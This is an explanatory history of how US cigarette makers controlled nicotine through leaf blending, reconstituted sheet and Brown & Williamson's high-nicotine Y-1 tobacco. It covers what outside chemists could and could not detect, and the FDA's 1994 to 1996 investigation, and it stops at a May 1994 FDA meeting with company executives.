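# How cigarette makers' nicotine control and additives stayed hidden in a product anyone could buy

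## What a chemist could learn from a bought cigarette before 1994

For well over a century, anyone could buy a pack of cigarettes and take one apart to study it. Chemists did a great deal of this product testing, which measures a product as sold, without the maker's records. But Americans learned how manufacturers set nicotine levels, and why several of them treated tobacco with ammonia, mostly from company documents and former employees. Much of that information came out after February 1994, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opened a formal investigation of the industry. The statute defines a drug by its intended effect, so the FDA had to show that manufacturers intended nicotine to affect the body, and chemical analysis of tobacco cannot establish intent.

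The tobacco plant produces nicotine naturally, and smoke delivers it very quickly. David Kessler, a physician and lawyer who ran the FDA from 1990 to 1997, told Congress in his *Statement on Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes* (1994) that inhaled nicotine reaches the brain within seven to nine seconds. There it prompts the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger that reinforces whatever behaviour came just before. Laboratory animals will press a lever to get nicotine, and they press less when another drug blocks nicotine's action. About 17 million Americans tried to quit smoking each year, and more than 15 million of them failed.

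A manufacturer has a commercial reason to watch nicotine. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, spent over $300 million on removing almost all the nicotine from tobacco and launching the result as a brand called Next. The company's president, William Campbell, told Congress that "the process worked, the resulting product did not," according to a hearing transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*.

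### From leaf to cigarette

An American brand starts as a blend, a recipe of tobacco types and leaf positions. The main types are bright tobacco (cured with heat from flues), burley (cured in air), and Oriental. Nicotine content varies by type. In one patent example that Kessler described, the burley started at 3.56 percent nicotine and the bright at 2.59 percent. Nicotine also usually rises from the bottom leaves of the plant to the top ones, so a buyer who selects leaf by stalk position also selects by nicotine, whether or not that is the aim. Soil and weather change the crop from year to year, and factories blend to even this out. The FDA's *Nicotine in Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco Is a Drug* (1996) quotes a joint submission in which the companies acknowledged that they blend for "consistency and uniformity".

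Reconstituted tobacco, a sheet made from stems, scraps and dust, makes up another 15 to 25 percent of the tobacco in a cigarette. Factories threw this waste away before the 1940s. In one method, based on papermaking, water draws the soluble substances, including nicotine, out of the tobacco. The factory forms the remaining fibre into a sheet, puts the soluble part back on it, and cuts up the sheet for the blend.

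Cigarette makers seem to have first made reconstituted tobacco sheet to save money. But a factory that has nicotine in a tank of liquid can, in principle, put back more or less than it took out. LTR Industries, a supplier, advertised its sheet under the headline "More Nicotine or Less". A 1985 trade article that Kessler quoted put the nicotine in standard sheet at 0.7 to 1.0 percent, and in LTR's at up to 3.5 percent. The cigarette companies told Congress that they did not adjust nicotine this way and that the process only loses nicotine. Their figures for the loss were oddly far apart, at 20 to 25 percent for Philip Morris and about 4 percent for American Tobacco, according to the Frontline transcript.

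The remaining choices are smaller. Makers puff some of the leaf, as a cereal company puffs rice, so that less tobacco fills the tube. They use additives such as flavourings, substances that keep the leaf moist, and ammonia compounds. Before 1994 the government kept the industry's ingredient lists confidential. Makers also choose a paper, whose porosity affects how fast the cigarette burns, and a filter, often with tiny ventilation holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. According to Campbell, filters cut the nicotine in smoke by 35 to 45 percent, and ventilation cuts it by a further 10 to 50 percent.

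### Nicotine in the tobacco and nicotine in the smoke

The simplest thing to measure is nicotine content, the amount of nicotine in the unburnt tobacco. Chemists give it in milligrams per cigarette or as a percentage of weight. The Surgeon General's *Reducing Tobacco Use* (2000) puts it at 8 to 10 milligrams for most manufactured cigarettes, regardless of how much nicotine is measured in the smoke by machine. A smoker usually absorbs 10 to 30 percent of the content. No federal rule required manufacturers to report each brand's nicotine content, ammonia, sugar or pH, so an outsider who wanted those numbers had to measure them. *Consumer Reports* measured nicotine content in 1957 and found that regular-size cigarettes with filters contained more nicotine, on average, than those without.

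Smoke is harder to study because it contains about 4,000 chemicals, but outside laboratories still measured individual poisons and carcinogens in it. They found that a brand's tar figure is a poor guide to the levels of many of them, including benzo[a]pyrene (a carcinogen), carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide. (Tar is the particulate matter in smoke, minus its water and nicotine.) By 1994, anyone who wanted to know what was poisonous in cigarette smoke was in a fairly good position to find out without seeing company files.

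Most people saw these measurements as nicotine yields, the amount of nicotine a smoking machine collects from one cigarette's smoke. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 7*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, decided in 1966 to let companies state tar and nicotine figures if a standard test supported them. From 1967 the FTC published yields for each brand, measured from cigarettes bought in shops around the country. The industry's Tobacco Institute later ran the testing laboratory. In 2008 the FTC rescinded its guidance and told advertisers to stop using terms that suggested it approved of any test.

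The machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette has burned down to a set butt length. A filter pad catches the particles for analysis. According to the National Cancer Institute, a government chemist named Ogg based his butt length on stubs he collected from ashtrays in hotels, restaurants and offices. People smoke differently from the machine. They puff harder or more often on a weak cigarette, and many cover the ventilation holes with their lips or fingers.

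A cigarette with more nicotine in its tobacco can yield less nicotine on a smoking machine. Brown & Williamson, another large manufacturer, launched Barclay in 1981 as an ultra-low-tar cigarette. Tests in 1982, which the FDA later cited, compared it with fourteen others, including the old-fashioned regular-strength Lucky Strike. Barclay's tobacco contained 12.80 milligrams of nicotine and Lucky Strike's contained 7.92, but the machine collected 0.15 milligrams from Barclay and 1.46 from Lucky Strike. That was just over 1 percent of Barclay's nicotine and about 18 percent of Lucky Strike's. Barclay's yield was so low because its filter had air channels that diluted the smoke. An FTC investigation found that smokers disrupted the flow of air through those channels and got considerably more nicotine and tar than the machine did. In 1983 the commission won a court order that stopped the company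 from advertising the machine's figures.

Someone comparing advertisements would have thought Barclay contained hardly any nicotine. A chemist who cut open cigarettes from both packs could have found out within a day or so how much it actually contained, but could only have guessed why Brown & Williamson wanted so much.

### Contents, method and purpose

People arguing about cigarettes tend to mix up three questions: what is in the product (contents), how the maker got it there (method), and why the maker wanted it there (purpose). Purpose means design intent, which is separate from the feature itself and its effect on smokers. A blend rich in nicotine has the same effect on a smoker whether the manufacturer chose it for addiction, for flavour or because the leaf was cheap that year.

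A chemist could measure the nicotine in a cigarette's tobacco, but that figure alone would not show how the manufacturer had reached it. Kessler described to Congress a patent for adding nicotine to tobacco. Nicotine sprayed on by itself makes harsh smoke, so the inventors first combined it with levulinic acid to form a salt. Adding one percent of the salt raised their blend from 1.66 to 2.05 percent nicotine. A manufacturer could also reach 2.05 percent by using more burley, leaves from higher up the stalk, or a reconstituted sheet with more nicotine. The figure could also come from an ordinary blend, which American Tobacco's chief executive testified contains 2 to 2.5 percent. A chemist who thought to look for levulinic acid might be able to tell whether the salt had been added, but leaves from the top of the plant would add no foreign substance to test for.

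Even a chemist who knew the method would not know the company's purpose. The company may have switched to upper leaves to give smokers a taste they liked, to make up for a new filter, to match the previous year's product after a weak harvest, or to give addicted customers enough nicotine to keep them buying. It could have had several of these reasons at once, and the 2.05 percent figure is equally good evidence for each.

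Outsiders did sometimes learn more, as they did with the filter cigarettes of 1957. *Consumer Reports* published what the cigarettes contained, and Stephen Wrather, who directed the tobacco division of the Agriculture Department's marketing service, explained how manufacturers kept the smoke strong. He told Congress that they had "moved up the stalk" for their filter blends, and that the richer leaf made the smoke as strong as it had been without a filter. Learning this took knowledge of the leaf trade, because analyzing the finished cigarette would not have revealed it. The manufacturers' purpose was less clear. According to a 1956 crop research report, which the FDA also quoted, filter cigarettes had raised demand for tobacco with "full aroma and flavor and a relatively high nicotine content". That description fits a company that cares about taste just as well as one that cares about nicotine.

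Patents were the other public source on method, and the FDA's investigators began with them. They found patents for adding nicotine to tobacco, filters and wrappers, for extracting it, and for moving it from one type of leaf to another. Kessler conceded that a patent does not necessarily show what a factory does. Campbell replied that Philip Morris held over 600 patents, had used only about a quarter of them, and had used none that Kessler cited except those for reducing nicotine. A chemist could therefore use patents to list possible recipes, but had no good way to tell which one was in a bought pack.

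### What the companies said in spring 1994

Kessler gave his evidence to a House subcommittee on 25 March 1994. Three weeks later the heads of seven tobacco companies answered under oath. Their main claims were that nicotine is in cigarettes because it occurs naturally in tobacco, that it is there for taste, and that its level follows the level of tar. All seven also denied that nicotine is addictive.

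The claim that nicotine occurs naturally is about how it gets into a cigarette, and it could be true even if much of what Kessler suspected was also true. Campbell said that Philip Morris added no nicotine and did not "manipulate nor independently control" its level. The executives acknowledged that tobacco extracts and the denatured alcohol that carries flavourings added tiny amounts, which at American Tobacco came to three to five parts per million. But a company can decide how much nicotine its customers get without adding any, by buying leaf from the top of the plant. Much of the later dispute was about this difference between adding nicotine and choosing its level.

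Measuring a cigarette could not have shown a chemist whether nicotine was there for taste, because that is a claim about the maker's purpose. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Winston and Camel, testified that nicotine improves the taste of smoke and how it feels on the palate. He defended fixed formulas on the grounds that smokers wanted "Winstons to taste like Winstons" (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Kessler replied that nicotine is acrid and that the industry had patented ways to hide its harshness. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle much, because people come to like plenty of harsh things.

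Anyone could, however, check the claim about tar against published figures. "Nicotine levels follow tar levels," said Andrew Tisch, the chairman of Lorillard. In the Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler* (2004), Kessler recalled that Tisch's colleague Alexander Spears had called the FTC's data the "easy proof" of this. So the FDA asked the FTC for the data, which showed that average nicotine yields, weighted by each brand's sales, had risen since 1982 while tar yields had not. According to Kessler, the FTC had never looked for rising nicotine-to-tar ratios in its data.

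Campbell disputed the trend, saying that both yields had been relatively flat for a decade. He attributed the higher nicotine-to-tar ratios in low-tar brands to filters, which he said remove tar more efficiently than nicotine. Research at Lorillard gave this explanation some support, finding that smoke from ventilated cigarettes is relatively rich in nicotine. The FDA answered with an ultra-low-tar version of Benson & Hedges, a Philip Morris brand, whose ratio was normal in 1978, high from 1979 to 1983, and normal again in 1984 and 1985. Heavy filtering evidently did not have to produce a high ratio. This example is weak on its own, because at tar levels near 1 milligram a small error shifts the ratio considerably. A laboratory could run a stronger test by measuring the nicotine in the tobacco directly, since filters act only on smoke and cannot explain a difference in the tobacco itself.

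### Dates of the FDA investigation

Most of the 1994 dates below come from Kessler's Department of Justice testimony.

- 1992 to 1993: a small FDA working group makes informal inquiries.
- 25 February 1994: Kessler replies by letter to petitions that ask the FDA to regulate certain cigarettes as drugs.
- 28 February 1994: the formal investigation begins.
- 25 March 1994: Kessler shows Congress the patents and the FDA's first measurements. Spears testifies for Lorillard.
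- 14 April 1994: the seven executives testify.
- May and June 1994: FDA officials question Brown & Williamson about the breeding of high-nicotine tobacco.
- 11 August 1995: the agency publishes its preliminary finding that nicotine in tobacco products is a drug, in the FDA's *Analysis Regarding The Food and Drug Administration's Jurisdiction Over Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes* (1995), and invites comments.
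- January to April 1996: the companies file comments, and two former Philip Morris scientists, William Farone and Ian Uydess, give statements.
- 28 August 1996: the agency publishes its final determination together with the FDA's *Regulations Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco* (1996).

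## Merit: the most nicotine in the tobacco of the lowest-tar variety

The FDA's most direct answer to the filter explanation was its analysis of the tobacco in Merit, a Philip Morris brand, which it had completed by March 1994. The agency's drug laboratory in St. Louis, which normally checked the potency and purity of medicines, measured nicotine in three versions. The tobacco was 1.46 percent nicotine in regular Merit, 1.67 percent in the light version, and 1.99 percent in Ultima, which had the lowest advertised yield. The nicotine concentration in Ultima's tobacco was about 36 percent higher than in regular Merit's.

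Kessler told Congress that this result had surprised the FDA. Philip Morris did not challenge the numbers, according to the agency's final determination in the Federal Register (1996).

These figures are nicotine concentrations, not the amount of nicotine in a whole cigarette. The companies pointed out that low-tar cigarettes also contain less tobacco. If an Ultima held 27 percent less tobacco than a regular Merit, the two would contain the same amount of nicotine. The difference in tobacco matters for estimating how much nicotine a smoker could get from an Ultima, but it matters less for determining what Philip Morris did, because using less tobacco does not raise its nicotine concentration.

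### The visit to Richmond

FDA officials also went to the Philip Morris plant in Richmond, Virginia, to ask the company directly. Kessler recalled in *Written Direct* that company representatives there insisted they did not manipulate nicotine. They said the ratio of tar to nicotine was fixed at 15 to 1, so nicotine went down whenever tar did.

That evening, several of the officials reviewed the ratios of the company's cigarettes in a hotel room and noticed that one of the lighter brands had a ratio closer to 10 to 1. The next day they asked for the formulas. The company then acknowledged that the ratio was not really fixed, and the officials concluded that blending produced the higher nicotine concentrations in the lighter cigarettes.

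These ratios are easier to compare with the company's research when nicotine is divided by tar. A tar-to-nicotine ratio of 15 to 1 becomes a nicotine-to-tar ratio of 0.067, and 10 to 1 becomes 0.10. For the same amount of tar, the second cigarette yields 50 percent more nicotine. Anyone could have found such a brand years earlier from the FTC's published yields. But the officials, unlike an ordinary buyer, could ask for the formula the next morning.

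### How blending keeps nicotine up

A company can lower a cigarette's tar by using less tobacco, filtering the smoke more or letting in more air, but these changes also lower nicotine. It can restore some of the nicotine without the tar by changing the type of tobacco. William Farone, Philip Morris's former director of applied research, told the FDA that tar depends on the weight of the tobacco, but that an all-burley cigarette yields more nicotine than an all-bright one of the same weight. A larger share of burley therefore raises nicotine relative to tar.

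Alexander Spears of Lorillard had given much the same recipe in a 1981 paper on tobacco leaf. He wrote that manufacturers raise nicotine by using less Oriental tobacco, stem and sheet, and more burley and upper leaves. He put the tobacco in the lowest-tar cigarettes at 2.2 percent nicotine, compared with 1.8 percent in regular ones. A Brown & Williamson scientist reported that year that ultra-low-tar blends contained about 20 percent more nicotine. In 1994, Spears told Congress that nicotine follows tar. His testimony did not flatly contradict his paper, because the paper was about the tobacco and the testimony was about the smoke. Still, Merit surprised the FDA, and it would have been less surprising to anyone who had read the paper.

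The nicotine content of a blend is the average of its ingredients' nicotine contents, weighted by their shares. Kessler had quoted Congress figures of 3.56 percent nicotine for a burley and 1.0 percent for a standard reconstituted sheet. With those ingredients, switching a tenth of the blend's weight from sheet to burley would raise its nicotine content by about 0.26 percentage points, more than the 0.21-point gap between regular and light Merit. Philip Morris may have used quite different ingredients, but the example shows roughly how small a change would have been enough.

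Ian Uydess, another former Philip Morris scientist, said that the company used its stored tobacco "much like a scientist would use a chemical stockroom" and routinely adjusted nicotine through the blend. Brown & Williamson went further and bred a high-nicotine tobacco, Y-1, for blending, though ordinary leaf was enough to make a cigarette like Ultima.

### Philip Morris's research on the ratio

Philip Morris had been studying nicotine-to-tar ratios since about 1970. In memos printed in the Congressional Record's *Tobacco and America's Youth* (1995), the company put the ratio for cigarettes made from natural leaf at 0.07, give or take 0.01. William Dunn, the psychologist who led the work, noted in a plan for 1973 that tar was falling and that "nicotine is presumed to be that which is sought" by smokers. He wanted to know whether a cigarette with a high ratio could sell.

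Some early results were discouraging. In one study, the researchers combined three levels of nicotine with three levels of tar, and smokers preferred low nicotine with high tar. But the lowest nicotine level was the one already in the company's flavourful filter cigarettes, so the study showed only that smokers did not want more nicotine than usual. It did not show how much they would want once tar was reduced.

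A 1974 study compared Marlboro with three cigarettes of around 10 milligrams of tar. One, with a nicotine-to-tar ratio of 0.12, was the first cigarette with so little tar to match Marlboro in both acceptability and strength. But tar had varied among the test cigarettes, so in 1975 Barbara Jones, Willie Houck and Peggy Martin repeated the study and controlled tar more tightly. They mailed cigarettes to 300 smokers of regular filter brands, half of them Marlboro smokers, and analysed ratings from 235. The smokers rated acceptability from 1 (dislike extremely) to 9 (like extremely) and strength from 1 (extremely weak) to 9 (extremely strong).

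| Cigarette | Tar (mg) | Nicotine (mg) | Nicotine-to-tar ratio | Alkaloids in tobacco (%) | Acceptability | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 18.0 | 1.03 | 0.057 | 1.47 | 5.77 | 5.34 |
| Test, low ratio | 10.4 | 0.68 | 0.065 | 1.49 | 5.32 | 4.34 |
| Test, middle ratio | 11.0 | 0.95 | 0.086 | 1.80 | 5.65 | 4.73 |
| Test, high ratio | 11.0 | 1.31 | 0.119 | 2.97 | 5.26 | 5.62 |

(Alkaloids are the family of compounds to which nicotine belongs, and nicotine makes up most of them in tobacco.)

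This time smokers found the cigarette with a ratio of about 0.09 as acceptable as Marlboro, and the one at 0.12 less acceptable. They rated the 0.12 cigarette stronger than Marlboro, even though it had far less tar. Jones, Houck and Martin concluded that the best ratio for a 10-milligram cigarette was "somewhat higher" than that of natural tobacco, and proposed trying 0.11 next, so Philip Morris had not settled on 0.12. The two studies suggest a best ratio between 0.09 and 0.12, but the differences in acceptability were only about half a point on a nine-point scale.

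Merit's lighter versions ended up in this range. The FDA reported in the Federal Register that king-size Merit Ultra Lights had a ratio of about 0.10 in the FTC's 1981 figures and the same ratio in 1994. Ultima also had a ratio of 0.10.

The St. Louis percentages can be used to estimate how much of this came from the blend. If the nicotine in smoke rises in proportion to the nicotine in tobacco, tobacco with 36 percent more nicotine would raise a natural ratio of 0.07 to about 0.095. The 1975 cigarettes suggest this assumption is roughly right, since doubling the alkaloids in the tobacco raised the ratio by about four-fifths. On this estimate, Ultima's blend could account for most of its unusual ratio, and the filter for only a small part. The estimate is rough because it ignores differences in ventilation and starts from a typical ratio rather than regular Merit's own.

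The match between Philip Morris's research and Merit is suggestive, but the researchers raised nicotine by spraying on nicotine citrate, a salt, while the company raised it in Merit's tobacco by blending. The researchers also warned that the citrate itself might have made the smoke seem stronger. They asked smokers how much they liked a cigarette and how strong it was, which a company interested only in taste would also ask. Dunn's remark about what smokers seek is better evidence of the company's purpose than the ratings are.

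In a similar case at R.J. Reynolds, researchers in the mid-1970s recommended a cigarette with 5 milligrams of tar and 0.5 to 0.8 milligrams of nicotine, which they thought was enough to give smokers the stimulation and relaxation they wanted. In 1981 the company's Winston Ultra Lights 100's yielded 5 milligrams of tar and 0.5 milligrams of nicotine.

### The trend in the FTC's figures

Merit was one brand, but the FTC's figures for the whole market had already undercut Spears's claim that they were "easy proof" against manipulation. The FDA found that from 1982 to 1991, nicotine yields in the lowest-tar category rose by about 15 percent while tar rose by about 3 percent. In the other two categories, nicotine rose and tar fell.

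The companies said that the FDA had picked 1982 as the starting point to distort the trend. But the FTC had done the averaging, and 1982 was the first year for which it had computer-readable data. The companies also blamed ordinary measurement error. The FDA replied that each variety's yield was an average over 100 cigarettes, that the trend rested on tens of thousands of measurements, and that the laboratory reserved four of its machine's twenty ports for monitor cigarettes to detect any drift. This objection seems weak, because such errors would mostly cancel out.

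A stronger objection was that smokers had shifted brands. A sales-weighted average can rise without any company changing a cigarette, if smokers move to varieties with more nicotine. The FDA answered that such a move should have raised tar as well. That does not fully rule out the objection, since smokers might have moved to varieties with more nicotine for the same tar. But companies would first have had to make those varieties, which leaves the question of why they did. The FDA also noted that nicotine rose when it averaged all three categories together, even though low-tar cigarettes had been gaining market share for years, which should have pulled that average down.

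A count of varieties avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on sales. In 1994, 88 of the 93 varieties with 6 milligrams of tar or less had a nicotine-to-tar ratio above 1 to 12 (0.083). That threshold is just above the top of the range Philip Morris had given for natural leaf. None of the 153 varieties with at least 14 milligrams of tar exceeded it. In the FTC's 1972 report, only 2 of 142 varieties did. Some of the change since then must reflect the growth of very-low-tar cigarettes, which were the ones with high ratios. The companies did not contest the 1994 counts, and they conceded that nicotine had risen among the lowest-tar cigarettes.

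They attributed the high ratios to filters and ventilation, as Campbell had, but these cannot account for the rise in nicotine relative to tar in the higher-tar categories. Philip Morris also objected that few of its own cigarettes had a ratio of 0.10. The FDA replied that over 90 varieties had at least that ratio in 1995, but that count included every company's cigarettes, so it did not really answer the objection. The FDA's better reply was that the ratio recommended in Philip Morris's research was only "somewhat higher" than the natural one, so it did not have to be 0.10.

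Finally, the companies pointed out that nicotine yields had fallen by 60 percent in forty years, which would be odd if the industry were determined to keep nicotine up. The FDA answered that yields had started above 2.5 milligrams, so they could fall a long way before smokers got too little nicotine. The fall stopped when yields came near the minimum that company researchers had identified. This explanation is plausible and fits the timing, but it depends on knowing the minimum, and the FDA took its figures for that from company documents. Someone with only the yields would have seen a long fall followed by a small rise, and could have explained it in several ways.

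Nicotine yields seem to have kept rising after the FDA's investigation. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, publicised a report that companies had significantly increased the nicotine in cigarette smoke between 1998 and 2004.

### Quality control, crops and taste

The St. Louis laboratory also found that nicotine varied about as little from cigarette to cigarette as a drug's active ingredient does from tablet to tablet. The cigarettes met the standards of the U.S. Pharmacopeia, the organisation that sets quality standards for American medicines. Kessler took this as a sign that manufacturers were tightly controlling nicotine.

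The companies replied that anyone who makes consumer goods from crops blends them for consistency. That seems right. A factory that thoroughly mixes a large batch of cut tobacco will make cigarettes with very similar nicotine, and probably very similar sugar, even if no one there is thinking about nicotine. The comparison with tablets sounds damning mainly because tablets are drugs. A better test would have been whether nicotine varied less than other substances in the leaf that manufacturers had less reason to care about.

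It is harder to keep nicotine consistent over the years by mixing alone. Nicotine in leaf from the same area can vary by as much as 100 percent from one year to the next, so buyers and blenders have to correct for it, using either nicotine or something that tracks it as a guide. The companies said that nicotine was not a principal criterion in buying leaf. But they bought by stalk position, which tracks nicotine, and Philip Morris confirmed that it regularly measured nicotine in its tobacco materials. The companies also said they had rejected high-nicotine leaf from drought years, which the FDA thought unsurprising, since too much nicotine makes smoke harsh.

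Neither crop variation nor blending for consistency explains Merit well. A dry summer would tend to raise nicotine in all three versions, and keeping each version the same from year to year does not require the lightest one to have the tobacco with the most nicotine. In their joint comments, the companies again denied that they "independently" controlled nicotine. The denial could be true if blenders chose leaf purely for flavour and got extra nicotine as a side effect. Thomas Sandefur, the head of Brown & Williamson, largely undermined that defence when he told Congress that his company had been trying to "maintain a certain amount of nicotine" in its low-tar cigarettes for better taste.

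That leaves taste, which was also Campbell's explanation of Ultima. He acknowledged that it had a richer blend than regular Merit and told Congress that the nicotine was "there for taste". The idea is reasonable on its face, since a heavily diluted cigarette tastes of very little and stronger leaf might help. The FDA accepted that flavour is one of the aims of blending. Its case against taste as the whole explanation, set out in the Federal Register, came largely from inside the industry:

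- A Philip Morris document that the company itself had quoted called nicotine "tasteless".
- Philip Morris had studied flavour with an instrument called an olfactometer, but by its own account none of that work involved nicotine.
- The industry had conducted or funded hundreds of studies of what nicotine does to the body, and could cite only a handful on what it does for taste.
- Uydess said that a cigarette with enough nicotine and mediocre flavour stood a better chance in the market than a tastier one with too little nicotine.

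The word quoted from the memo is the weakest of these pieces of evidence, because nicotine can still irritate the throat and be part of what smokers notice. The imbalance in the research is more persuasive, because companies that valued nicotine chiefly for its flavour would presumably have put more effort into studying its taste.

None of this was available to someone with a few packs of Merit and a laboratory. They could have found that Philip Morris put tobacco with more nicotine in the lightest version and, with the FTC's tables, that nicotine-to-tar ratios were high across most of the ultra-low-tar market. They could then have reasonably inferred that manufacturers were choosing blends that kept nicotine from falling as far as tar, and doubted anyone who called the ratio fixed. They still would not have known whether the blenders wanted flavour or a dose of nicotine. In March 1994, Kessler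 told Congress that the FDA did not yet have all the evidence it needed on the manufacturers' intent.

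## Y-1: a high-nicotine tobacco that left the finished cigarette looking ordinary

Philip Morris kept up the nicotine in Merit by blending ordinary leaf. American flue-cured tobacco usually contains 2.5 to 3.5 percent nicotine, but Brown & Williamson bred a flue-cured plant with about 6 percent, called it Y-1, and by 1993 was selling it in five varieties of cigarette. A chemist who measured the nicotine in those cigarettes would probably have noticed nothing unusual. The FDA learned about Y-1 from a former employee, a patent and eventually the company itself.

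### Breeding the plant

The idea of breeding tobacco for its nicotine level predates Y-1. A Brown & Williamson official named Griffith once reminded a correspondent that the company had a research programme "to obtain, by genetic means, any level of nicotine desired", and added that the nicotine level of its cigarettes "was not obtained by accident". Lawyers for Minnesota introduced the letter when the state sued the industry, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Attorney*. In 1976, researchers at BATCO, Brown & Williamson's parent company, predicted "a forthcoming demand for high nicotine tobaccos", because the industry wanted more nicotine relative to tar in its low-tar cigarettes.

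Brown & Williamson began work on a high-nicotine tobacco in the late 1970s and continued for about a decade. According to the FDA, the breeders crossed commercial tobacco with *Nicotiana rustica*, a wild species very high in nicotine but too harsh for commercial cigarettes, to keep the nicotine without the harshness. In its American patent application, the company described the new tobacco, Y-1, as easy to grow and, unlike other high-nicotine tobaccos, pleasant in taste and aroma. The company also made the plant male-sterile so that nobody else could grow a crop and keep the seed.

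In 1983 DNA Plant Technology, a biotechnology company in Oakland, California, signed a contract to grow and improve high-nicotine tobacco. According to the government's later criminal charge, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Files First Criminal Action in Tobacco Fraud Investigation* (1998), Brown & Williamson supplied Y-1 to the company, which then worked on it. It is hard to tell how much of the work each company did. DNA Plant Technology complained in June 1994 that Kessler had distorted its role, according to BioCentury's *DNAP Contests Kessler's Accusations* (1994). The FDA attributed Y-1's doubled nicotine to crossbreeding, though newspapers called the tobacco genetically engineered.

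Brown & Williamson grew the crop in Brazil. Prosecutors alleged that it did so partly to hide the project and partly because federal regulations barred American farmers from growing such strong tobacco commercially. The cigarette companies cited similar rules in their comments to the FDA, arguing that the government's minimum standards for tobacco varieties kept high-nicotine plants out of cultivation. Even if the standards kept those plants out of every field in the United States, a company could still import the leaf.

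The five varieties, all king-size, were regular and light Viceroy, regular and light Richland, and light Raleigh. Kessler testified that Y-1 made up about 10 percent of the tobacco in each, according to the Roanoke Times' *High-Octane Tobacco Bred* (1994).

### Why measuring nicotine would not reveal it

Suppose a blend is 15 percent Y-1, at 6 percent nicotine, and 85 percent other tobacco, at an average of 1.9 percent. These figures are illustrative and are not Brown & Williamson's recipe. The nicotine content of the blend is:

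0.15 × 6.0 + 0.85 × 1.9 = 0.90 + 1.615 = 2.515 percent

An ordinary blend can contain 2.5 percent nicotine without any special tobacco. A blend with closer to the reported 10 percent Y-1 can reach the same level if the rest of its leaf is slightly stronger.

| Y-1 in the blend | Nicotine in the Y-1 | Nicotine in the other tobacco | Nicotine in the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5% | 2.5% |
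| 10% | 6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 6% | 1.9% | 2.5% |

To measure nicotine content, a chemist typically grinds up the tobacco, extracts the nicotine and compares its weight with that of the sample. Grinding mixes strong leaf with weak, so the result is an average, and nicotine from Y-1 is identical to nicotine from any other tobacco. Many recipes can therefore give the same result, and a better instrument would not help the chemist tell them apart.

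To the manufacturer, the recipes are quite different. In the example where Y-1 makes up 15 percent of the blend by weight, it supplies more than a third of the nicotine, so the blender can fill more of the cigarette with low-nicotine material, such as reconstituted sheet, or use less tobacco altogether. Either could save money, and using less tobacco also lowers tar.

### Tests that might have worked

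A suspicious chemist could have tested the tobacco one shred at a time. Some shreds in a Viceroy would have come from Y-1, and they might have contained about twice as much nicotine as the flue-cured shreds around them. But nicotine can move between shreds in a finished blend, which would have blurred the difference. Leaf from the top of the plant or from a dry year can also be unusually high in nicotine, so a few very strong shreds would have been only weak evidence of a new kind of plant.

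Genetic testing was more promising, because crossing leaves traces in a plant's DNA. By the early 1990s, laboratories could copy short stretches of DNA until there was enough to study, so a chemist could in principle have looked for fragments of *Nicotiana rustica* in a bought cigarette. But curing and processing damage DNA. Finding some wild DNA would also have proved little, because breeders had already used wild relatives of tobacco to make commercial varieties resistant to disease. The chemist would have needed a stretch that Y-1 had and ordinary tobacco lacked. The obvious way to find one was to compare the two plants, but Brown & Williamson and its partners controlled the Y-1 seed.

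A genetic test was thus practical mainly for someone who already knew about Y-1 and could get a sample. That person could have used it to show that a pack contained Y-1 and catch the company in a false denial, but not to learn why Brown & Williamson wanted the plant.

### The samples compared with Merit

Some cigarettes made with Y-1 would have given unusual readings on a smoking machine. On 16 July 1985, B.B. Chakraborty of Brown & Williamson reported on test cigarettes whose tar-to-nicotine ratios were 25 to 30 percent lower than those of the corresponding Merit styles. Chakraborty wrote in the memo, which Kessler later discussed in court, that this showed "the tar to nicotine ratios in smoke can indeed be altered" with high-nicotine tobacco.

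Those figures mean that the test cigarettes gave 33 to 43 percent more nicotine per milligram of tar than Merit, which already had a high nicotine-to-tar ratio. King-size Merit Ultra Lights had a ratio of about 0.10 in 1981. If the Merit that Chakraborty used had the same ratio, the matching Y-1 sample was at about 0.13 or 0.14. Philip Morris's panel in 1975 had preferred Marlboro to a cigarette with a ratio of 0.12, so Brown & Williamson may have been able to raise nicotine further than smokers would have liked.

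Merit was a competitor's product, so its filter, paper and other tobacco presumably differed from those in the test cigarettes, and Y-1 may not account for the whole gap. A better experiment would have compared two Brown & Williamson cigarettes that were identical except for the Y-1. Still, the memo is good evidence of what the company was trying to do, because its researchers were checking how far the new tobacco could change the ratio.

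If Brown & Williamson had sold cigarettes like these, anyone could have seen the high ratio in the FTC's tables, but not what caused it. The company said it never sold any. As far as Kessler knew, the company did not give the FDA the memo during the investigation, so the agency had to make its case from other evidence.

### How the FDA discovered Y-1

Jeffrey Wigand, who had worked in research and development at Brown & Williamson, told the FDA to look for patents on high-nicotine tobacco that breeders had developed by combining conventional crossing with genetic techniques. He met Kessler several times in Kessler's office, at first in confidence, and Kessler recalled that he was "exceptionally anxious". Kessler's rule was to rely on none of the FDA's informants until the agency could corroborate what they said, but Wigand's tip was easy to check.

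An FDA librarian searched the patent databases and found a Brazilian patent, written in Portuguese, for a tobacco plant with about 6 percent nicotine. The patent belonged to Brown & Williamson, and the inventors worked for that company and for DNA Plant Technology. The FDA also found an application for an American patent. The patent office had not approved it, and Brown & Williamson appealed but dropped the appeal about a week before Kessler first testified to Congress in March 1994. The timing looks suspicious, but when Kessler described the withdrawal to Congress that June, he declined to speculate about the reason.

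The FDA still had to find out whether Brown & Williamson had used the plant. On 3 May 1994, agency officials met company executives, and Ann Witt of the FDA asked whether the company had bred a high-nicotine tobacco. The executives said no, and that "it wasn't feasible", according to Witt's testimony in the Roanoke Times. Kessler recalled the executives saying that voluntary industry agreements prevented anyone from growing or selling such tobacco in the United States. Kendrick Wells, a company lawyer, acknowledged that the company might have given some money for university studies.

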